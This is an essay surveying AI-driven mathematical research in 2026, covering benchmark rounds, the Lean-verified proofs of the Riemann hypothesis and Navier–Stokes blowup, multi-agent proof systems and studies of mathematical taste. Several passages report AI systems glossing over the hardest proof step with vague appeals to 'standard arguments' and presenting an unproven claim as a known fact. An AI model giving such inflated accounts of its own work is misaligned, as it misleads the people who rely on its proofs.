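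*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes a test of this approach on open problems. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 questions posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest. Trial and error can therefore replace some know-how, but more than 97% of the Erdős problems in the test remained unsolved.

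People were supposed to be able to state Simon's rules of thumb. In a modern system, the guidance comes from billions of numbers inside a neural network, which nobody can read as rules. Chuma and colleagues argue that proof checking has moved the tacit part of the work without removing it. If so, AI systems have their own tacit knowledge, which may not resemble a mathematician's.

### Careful about the easy parts

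The best evidence that AI systems lacked some of the experts' know-how comes from First Proof's June 2026 round. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to write out routine parts in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

One example is a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in linear algebra. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether a certain order-reversing symmetry extends to a larger collection of objects. It does, and they expected that proving the extended symmetry valid would be harder than constructing it. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph. The referees said the standard arguments it relied on were not enough. ProofCouncil described the key claim as a known fact, but no published paper proves it. The referees thought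 the claim was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work.

On a June problem about von Neumann algebras, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a paper in place of the main technical argument and did not explain how to apply it. One referee agreed that the approach works, but wrote that "this is by no means obvious or routine".

Human authors write "by standard arguments" too, but specialists who use the phrase can usually supply the argument. A model can learn the phrase from thousands of papers without learning when it is justified. However, vagueness at the hardest step does not prove that missing know-how caused the failures, because any solver is most likely to get stuck there, and a bluffing student would be vague there too.

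Giving the systems expert hints would help separate the two explanations. First Proof's contributors had to describe their main idea before the test, and those descriptions could serve as hints. For the shareholder problem, a hint could direct a system to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, the link that ProofCouncil missed. If the system then reached the authors' result, it had lacked specialist knowledge but not the ability to use it. A hint would probably help less with the matroid problem, where the difficulty was in carrying out the verification.

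### Solving problems without the insiders' knowledge

If unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle, AI systems should do best on problems that nobody has such knowledge about. One June problem came close to this, since it asked about a space of word matchings that Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors had only just defined and no specialist had experience with. All four systems solved that problem, while none solved the one about von Neumann algebras.

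Other results from the same round fit this explanation less well. The human proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation used a technique that was not standard in the area, but ProofCouncil found and used it too. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer contributed a counting problem that they thought depended on knowing a "trick" from Lentfer's doctoral research. Three systems solved it, each with a different formula. The trick was already available in writing, and at least one of the systems clearly used Lentfer's work.

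Later results make it hard to argue that a lack of unwritten knowledge keeps AI out of whole fields. OpenAI's October release covered most broad areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues note that it appears to settle 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important.

Correct proofs also do not seem to require the mental pictures that people use. On the June problem about lattices, GPT-5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as the human authors, but one referee described its proof as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The referees still judged the proof essentially flawless. None of the eight solutions to Sarkar's problem or to Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands included a figure, although people in those areas would expect one, and seven of the eight passed.

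The missing pictures and explanations matter more to readers. First Proof reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's October solutions received negative average scores for exposition, although nearly all of them were correct.

### When a proof is too smooth

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains, as the referees do, that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the most interesting parts. But he also worries about what will happen when the writing improves.

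When human authors struggle with part of an argument, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apology for a technicality, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or a visibly reworked paragraph. Tao calls these signs "natural friction". Readers can use them to see where to slow down, and he considers them one of the main ways in which mathematicians in a field pass on tacit knowledge. An AI system that polishes a proof may remove these signs along with the typing errors, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Readers would then find the proof hard to learn from, even though it is easy to read.

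Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain. Tao reproduces a page that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought and eventually looked forward to reading them. But Tao is an exceptional reader, and others may have given up. Some of them might have learned more from a version that was easier to read.

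If companies published their AI systems' reasoning, mathematicians could also see which parts of a problem were difficult. OpenAI's record of the unit distance proof, for example, let Arul Shankar see where most of the effort had gone. But Tao notes that current AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems, especially when a company keeps a model's workings secret.

### The next generation of mathematicians and models

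Thurston's experience with foliations suggests what could happen if AI systems prove theorems faster than people can understand them. According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has already noticed that AI results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations and attract few newcomers. The people who prompted the systems often cannot answer questions about the proofs. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

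The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture led to follow-up work within days, but it was short enough for anyone to check, and the conjecture was famous enough for experts to drop other work. A 150-page proof of a lesser-known result may not attract the same attention.

Students could also miss the chance to develop judgement. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that they build it by getting stuck and trying again, and that AI now lets them produce correct work without doing so. There is some evidence of this effect outside mathematics. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it. Tao thinks teachers of young mathematicians should restrict AI use quite tightly.

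However, the informal channels Thurston describes have always favoured people in the right departments. Moradifam points out that a mathematically mature reader can now get help from AI with an advanced topic without first finding an expert. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes that he already asks language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and suggest approaches, though he finds that they still need considerable supervision.

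Tao observes that AI systems learned from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and reorganising. If mathematicians stop doing this for new results, later models may have to learn from proofs that nobody has digested. Lean proofs would at least give them arguments with no missing steps, but little indication of why anyone thought of those arguments.

People could also record more of what they leave unwritten. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) recalls analysing transcripts of what programmers said aloud as they worked, for a doctoral thesis on how they understand code. Similar recordings of mathematicians at a blackboard would preserve some of their false starts and mental pictures, for students as well as for AI systems.

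## Can AI agents carry a research project through to the end?

Much of the work in a long research project never appears in the finished proof. Someone has to remember what has failed and why, decide when to abandon an approach, revise the plan, and notice when a result that later work relies on is false. First Proof's June round gave AI systems only 24 hours, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so neither tests these abilities well. Better evidence comes from a few longer projects in 2026, above all the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

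### What makes a long project hard

In a long project, agents write far more than a model can take in at once. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving one problem in September 2026. A model that could take in a million tokens at once would see less than a thousandth of 1% of that. The agents therefore have to keep good notes. If an agent records that an approach failed but not why, another agent may repeat the mistake, or avoid the approach after someone has removed the obstacle.

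The decision to abandon an approach depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and each day's work on a sound approach has a 10% chance of producing a proof. After 10 days without a proof, the chance that the approach is sound falls to about 26%, and after 20 days to 11%. At some point it makes sense to try something else. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and some of the best proofs came from people who persisted long after others would have stopped.

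A false lemma can do more damage than a dead end, because other results may depend on it. In November 2026, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo appeared that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument relies on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo had said the manuscript was far from ready.

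### How agents share the work

Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind described in February 2026, has three parts: one writes a proof in ordinary language, another checks it for errors, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checker accepts the proof or the system gives up. Separating the roles helps because a model tends to accept an argument it has just written. Aletheia can also decline to answer, as it did on four of the ten problems in First Proof's February trial.

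However, its checker was far from reliable. Google DeepMind tried Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and experts graded 200 of the answers that had passed the system's own checks. Of these, 137 were wrong and would have undermined any project that built on them. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

Prove2Me is the platform behind the 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. A shared plan and tree of statements serve as the project's notes, and Lean checks the proofs, so agents can safely build on any lemma that has passed.

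The largest projects also run many attempts in parallel. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares such a system to a research team. Some agents propose strategies, split them into smaller claims and try to prove those claims, while others supervise, compare progress and drop dead ends. A person frames the question and guides the work.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

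The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

The two are equal because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. For instance, the term 1/12ˢ comes from multiplying 1/4ˢ in the expansion of the first factor by 1/3ˢ in the expansion of the second.

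These formulas work only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have real part 1/2. The first of these above the real axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i. Pagel notes that people had already checked the first 12 trillion zeros numerically.

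The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime. Adding up 1/ln t as far as a billion gives an estimate of about 50,849,200 primes. The true number is 50,847,534, about 1,700 fewer. Each zero adds a fluctuation to this difference. A zero with real part 0.9 would add a fluctuation that grows roughly like x⁰·⁹, but if all the real parts are 1/2, no fluctuation grows faster than √x. If the hypothesis is true, the difference at a billion must be less than about 26,100.

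### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The number theorist Levent Alpöge had intended since student days to work on the hypothesis eventually. The starting point was a method for a related problem that mathematicians had already solved.

That problem is to count the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in remainder arithmetic. For a prime p, the number of solutions using remainders on division by p differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 5, the equation has eight solutions, so the difference is 3, and the limit is about 4.5. The √p in this limit resembles the √x in the count of primes, and mathematicians call the general statement the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. André Weil proved it around 1940, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for some of these curves.

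Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ does at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

It is hard to do the same with whole numbers. A polynomial has a repeated zero where its derivative is also zero, but a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and looked for a setting where a similar combination could supply the missing multiplicity. The search led to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. A chain of lifts would imitate multiplicity, with each lift adding a little more.

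For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar surprises.

Alpöge chose the problem, picked the method to imitate and guided the search to the right setting. Claude then did much of the technical work, including some on symmetric functions, a subject Alpöge admits to knowing little about. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

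Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline of the project covers 41 days, from October 6 to November 16, 2026, and begins with a result OpenAI announced. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of Stepanov's method without multiplicity, so the project also built on another company's AI work.

This account of the division of labour is Alpöge's own. Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, and Alpöge says the descriptions of the parts Claude understood better largely paraphrase Claude's summaries and may need correcting.

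### Checking and shortening 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. A version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. Its first theorem began with the fact that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2.

The checking took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that same evening that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two checkers written independently of Lean's own had accepted the full proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

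The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Experts had already vetted the statement because it was part of mathlib, so nobody had to read new definitions first, as with the classification of finite simple groups. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched mathlib's statement exactly.

To guard against bugs in Lean, the communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they can never accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered.

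The certified result covers both the original hypothesis and the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, as Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. These functions track primes in particular remainder classes, such as the primes that end in 7.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it. The original proof's length was evidently due more to how the agents had worked than to what the theorems require.

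Lean had confirmed every step of the proof, but shortly before the short version appeared, Kevin Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

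AI agents have made a start. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 simpler statements, but does not yet prove any of them in full. According to McBurnett, Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems in less than ten days, assuming three published theorems. AI systems can evidently reuse a method before people have a readable explanation of why it works.

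### The Navier–Stokes equations

The other Millennium Prize problem that AI helped to solve in 2026 concerns the flow of fluids. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems.) The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid that cannot be compressed are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is what causes it. The second equation keeps the volume of each piece constant. Without the stickiness term, these become the Euler equations.

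The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the velocity grows without limit in finite time. Under the official rules, a blowup with a smooth outside force counts as a solution, but many mathematicians consider the case without a force the real problem.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked on such questions for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tao (2026) describes the strategy as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and they then amplify the next, finer ones. Earlier versions of the strategy needed a rough outside force.

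Progress was slow until August 15, when Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean confirmed the result a week later. Buckmaster said the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. People supplied the programme and chose the direction, and the models did much of the work of completing it.

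OpenAI worked very differently. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up, again with a smooth outside force. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.

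The agents had a proof of the Navier–Stokes result after about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI claims it used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million. However, OpenAI used an unreleased model whose true cost is unknown.

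It is harder to tell what people contributed. The paper's only listed author is "OPENAI", and *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) objects that this hides who supplied the strategy and what the agents did. Buckmaster says OpenAI first described the human input as very small. Buckmaster then learned during a call that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches and started the model on easier problems.

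Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It added that the two proofs differ significantly.

The rumour may have helped because it gave OpenAI, like a contestant at the IMO, some reason to believe that a solution was within reach. This made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on the search.

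On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, again with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. Tao explains that they followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists nearby.

Such a flow can blow up if, for example, each repetition is half the size of the last, twice as fast, and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, the infinitely many repetitions together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. The speed doubles each time, so it grows without limit within those 4/3 seconds. The second stage of the proof resembles showing that 2 has a square root near 1.414. Since 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more, an exact root must lie between 1.414 and 1.415.

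Tao writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily and that their paper still needs work to become a properly written proof. Their companion result with Matei Coiculescu, a blowup of the Euler equations without a force, already has a readable proof.

### How much research needs a long project?

These projects differ greatly from most AI results of 2026:

| Result | What people contributed | Duration or computing |
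|---|---|---|
| Typical OpenAI result from October | The problem, usually in one prompt | Equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Unit distance counterexample | The problem | A single attempt |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | The problem and an unclear amount of guidance | 88 hours with about 10,000 agents |
| Euler with a force | The problem, an existing programme and guidance | Almost a year |
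| Riemann hypothesis | The problem, a method to imitate and guidance | 41 days |

If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work between them, so the project was much larger than its duration suggests. Parallel work suits problems that split into independent parts, but some steps have to wait for others. For example, Alpöge and Claude had to think of using a chain of theta lifts before they could choose its length.

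Most new AI results evidently did not require a long project. Even the unit distance problem was solved in a single attempt. People spend some of their months on a problem learning techniques and reading papers, and a model that has already absorbed the literature can skip much of that.

But these counts favour short projects, because companies can afford thousands of cheap attempts and only a few expensive ones. Nobody knows how many of the problems that OpenAI failed to solve before its October release could be solved with a month of work. In the test by Jenne and colleagues, later passes that started from the notes of failed ones produced more answers, so longer effort may solve at least some problems.

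### What nobody has shown yet

In all of these cases, people chose the problem and knew what would count as success, such as a Lean proof of a known statement. A research programme that lasts several years has no such clear end point. Whoever runs it has to judge from time to time whether its definitions are useful and whether its original question is still worth pursuing. No AI system has chosen and completed a programme of this kind. The strongest systems are only months old, so none has had time to do so.

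Longer collaborations are beginning to appear. Pagel reports that the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked closely with GPT-6 Astra for months on a candidate theory of quantum gravity. A person was again involved throughout.

It is also unclear how much the human guidance mattered. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems in September, but the company announced a solution only for Navier–Stokes. Two months later, Claude proved the hypothesis with Alpöge's guidance. Alpöge's choice of method may have been essential, but Claude is also a different model, had 41 days, and could build on a result from October. A fairer test would give one model the same problem and computing budget with and without an expert to guide it.

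## Can AI systems choose good questions and judge which results matter?

To run a research programme alone, an AI system would have to decide which questions deserve months of work and which results are worth keeping. A proof checker cannot help with either decision. Mathematicians rely on taste for both, and several have tried to explain what taste consists of.

### What mathematicians mean by taste

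In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy contrasts serious theorems with curiosities. One curiosity is that, apart from trivial cases, only two four-digit numbers are multiples of themselves written backwards: 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089. This fact doesn't lead to any further mathematics, whereas Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant mathematical ideas. He also valued depth, which he didn't equate with difficulty. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers and thought that a deep theorem needs ideas from a lower layer. He considered the proof that √2 is irrational deeper than Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because it involves irrational numbers and not just whole ones.

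The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that mathematical invention is mostly selection, because anyone can combine known facts in endless ways and nearly all the combinations are useless. He believed that a mathematician's mind unconsciously tries many of them and notices the ones that appeal to its sense of beauty. These tend to be useful too, because they connect facts that people had thought unrelated. He admitted that this sense can mislead, since some of his sudden ideas were false but would have been elegant if true.

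Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty qualities that people might mean by the phrase, from solving a major problem to explaining an old result well. Tao does not rank them, but suggests that good mathematics tends to belong to a larger story and to lead to more good mathematics.

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers distinguishes people who solve problems to understand mathematics better from people who seek understanding to solve problems. Theory builders usually belong to the first group. Gowers defends the second, and points out that in combinatorics the lasting contribution is often a general principle that appears in a theorem's proof but not in its statement. The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a similar point, recounted in Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), by imagining a machine that decides whether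 any mathematical statement is true. The machine's answers would lack the methods, constructions and connections that mathematicians get from proofs.

These writers suggest judging a result by whether it connects different fields, whether other people use it, and whether it explains something. A program can count fields and uses, at least roughly. Whether a result explains something is harder to measure, though one sign is that people who understand it can handle cases they could not handle before.

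### An important theorem and a hard puzzle

Tao's own example is Szemerédi's theorem. By this theorem, any set that contains a fixed share of the whole numbers in the long run, such as one in a thousand, must contain evenly spaced runs of every finite length. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured this in 1936, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975.

It can be compared with a puzzle about the number 196, in which you reverse a number's digits, add the result to the original, and repeat. Starting from 57 gives 57 + 75 = 132 and then 132 + 231 = 363, which is a palindrome because it reads the same in both directions. Starting from 196 gives 887, 1675, 7436 and 13783. Computers have continued this sequence to numbers with hundreds of millions of digits without finding a palindrome. Proving that it never produces one looks extremely hard.

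Szemerédi's theorem does well on all three tests. Mathematicians have proved it using graph theory, the study of changing systems, and a form of wave analysis. A lemma from the original proof became a standard tool in graph theory. Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. The proofs also show why Szemerédi's theorem holds. Any large set can be split into a part with a regular pattern and a part that behaves as if it were random, and both produce evenly spaced runs.

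The 196 puzzle depends on writing numbers in base ten, and no important theorem relies on its answer. But Gowers's point applies here too, because a method that solved the puzzle and worked on other problems could matter a great deal even though the answer did not. It is therefore risky to judge a question before anyone has answered it.

### Comparing models' judgements with people's

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared how people and language models judge school contest problems. They recruited 63 people online, who thought about each problem for at least a minute and then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve models rated the same problems.

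The models' average ratings for interest followed people's fairly closely, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation in the human averages, depending on the model. The average ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models matched the human averages about as well as possible.

However, the models tied interest much more closely to difficulty than people did. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, but at least 90% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A system that equated interest with difficulty would choose to work on the 196 puzzle because it is hard.

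Mishra and colleagues also asked three of the models to write interesting problems, removed the invalid ones, and had people rate the rest. Each model's problems received an average rating of about 60 out of 100. But none of the 12 models could reliably predict which of these problems people would like. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, which could be due to chance.

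Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how well different methods could predict which theorems mathematicians single out in research-level mathematics. These are theorems that mathlib contributors name as the main results of a file, that curators list as notable, or that have well-known names. The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same area. Guessing would give 50%.

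| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| All features known once it is proved | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Features and language model combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Mathematicians tended to single out theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several areas. This is close to what Hardy meant by depth and seriousness. These preferences seemed to hold across different areas of mathematics.

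Definitions were much harder to judge. The features known in advance identified the main definitions only 61% of the time, and the language model 55%. Later use was a better guide, at 68%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible, which may become clear only with hindsight. This is a problem for theory building, where someone has to choose definitions before anyone has used them.

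The methods that succeeded are also fairly imprecise. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with close variants written by a model, the language model picked the real one in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. In a separate test on ordinary papers, the features and the language model together were right only 60% of the time when predicting which results later authors would cite.

AI rankings of open problems, such as the one that Leech and colleagues compared with OpenAI's October release, may mostly repeat what mathematicians have written about famous problems, which would make them less useful for a question that nobody has discussed yet. Gangloff found that the language model's main advantage was its knowledge of the results that people already teach and list as landmarks.

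### Learning taste from citations

Citations can be used to train taste as well as measure it, because they provide a verifiable reward for something that had seemed to lack one. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period but with clearly different citation counts. They trained a model to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations, and rewarded it for correct predictions.

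The best trained model was right on 89.7% of the mathematics pairs, up from 79.9% before training. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 84.8%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the trained model scored 86.5%. Training only on computer science papers also improved its results in mathematics, though by less.

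Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas. It proposed several follow-up ideas for the same paper, a trained judge compared them in pairs, and each idea's reward was the proportion of comparisons it won. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time.

Nobody carried out these ideas, so the result shows only that language models favor them. In one example, the model read a paper called *The Invisible Leash* and proposed a sequel, *Beyond the Leash*. Papers on crowded topics also get more citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important papers may receive few at first. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to predict what a research community will notice, but weaker evidence that it can find a question the community has overlooked.

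### Systems that pose their own questions

Programs have been posing mathematical questions for fifty years. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes AM, a program that computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s. It started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 250 rules of thumb, and arrived at the concept of prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew both, and Lenat had written the rules by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model develops the rules for judging concepts. These rules worked better than fixed ones, but only in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields.

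Language models can now produce questions that are new to specialists. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used one model to write problems in differential geometry and another to criticise them until they met a list of criteria. The system produced 665 problems, many of which Chen and Jiang considered new and valuable but "not so exciting". They considered none comparable to the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces that mathematicians worked on for a century.

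In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026), each agent received one of 30 papers and had to propose a conjecture that built on it. Some agents kept a graph of how theorems in related papers extended one another, while others worked without a prescribed method.

One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. On each turn, a player takes any number of tokens from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The positions in which the player to move loses against perfect play, such as (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7), follow a pattern based on the golden ratio. The paper proved that however someone changes the outcomes of finitely many positions, the pattern eventually returns, shifted by a whole number.

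Both agents tried to extend this to a family of similar games and found that whole-number shifts did not work. The agent without a graph went back to the original game and proposed a narrow refinement. The agent with a graph followed citations to a 2009 paper in which fractional shifts appeared in special cases, and proposed a conjecture that covered both results.

A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the conjectures without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the graph agent's for eight papers. With so few papers, this could be chance. Three language models also picked the graph agent's conjectures in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The models rated these conjectures as more significant but less likely to be true. None of the conjectures has been proved, and comparing the two agents doesn't show whether either produces conjectures worth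 a mathematician's time.

The best-known AI results of 2026 all answered questions that people had posed, including the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. *Moonshine* (2026) describes a possible exception on a smaller scale, in which an agent studied the Jacobian conjecture without trying to settle it. The agent proposed a related conjecture about a class of neural networks, then looked for conditions under which it holds. The value of the new conjecture depends on whether other people find a use for it.

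There is no accepted test for this kind of work, and Abouzaid and colleagues had none to propose in June 2026. *MECA* (2026), published the following month, describes an agent that must work out the conclusion of an article it has not seen. This task is easy to score, but it rewards the agent for asking what people have already asked. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes a stricter standard proposed by the number theorist Bryan Birch. Among other things, a machine's discovery should uncover a concrete mathematical structure and be important enough to spark new research. That could take years to establish.

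### What happens after the proof

Even when people choose the question, someone has to decide what to do with the answer. In the essay based on his 2026 Congress lecture, Tao starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds to it whenever he finds something missing. He ends up with five stages:

1. Proof: someone finds an argument.
2. Verification: people or computers confirm that it is correct.
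3. Exposition: someone explains it so that other mathematicians can understand it.
4. Publication: referees and editors assess it, and the community digests and accepts it.
5. Canonicalization: mathematicians state the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, connect it with related results and put it in textbooks.

Canonicalization can take a long time. Around 1830, the French mathematician Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using roots. A referee found his manuscript incomprehensible, and it appeared in print only in 1846, after his death. Camille Jordan's treatise of 1870 made the ideas much more widely available, and the version that most students now learn owes a lot to Emil Artin's lectures of the 1930s and 1940s. Tao considers canonicalization, the last stage, the most valuable and the least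 suited to AI.

Tao expects proofs to pile up between the stages, because AI speeds up some stages much more than others. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce. He proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

Tao warns more broadly about Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Counting solved problems used to be a reasonable way to measure progress, because someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, explained it and trained students to use it. An AI system can solve the problem without any of this happening. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to raise the count without the progress that used to come with it, because generative models are good at producing answers that look satisfactory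 and companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise.

AI found trivial counterexamples to some of the conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' random sample. Each one counts as a settled conjecture but taught mathematicians almost nothing. Similarly, a model trained to maximise predicted citations may learn to write fashionable abstracts instead of choosing good questions.

### What models may still lack

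In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a conversation published on September 1, Litt praised some recent AI results, including the unit distance counterexample. He thinks models are good at long calculations, combining known methods and searching huge numbers of possibilities. In his view, they are still weak at intuition, building theories, picking the right questions and seeing how a whole subject fits together.

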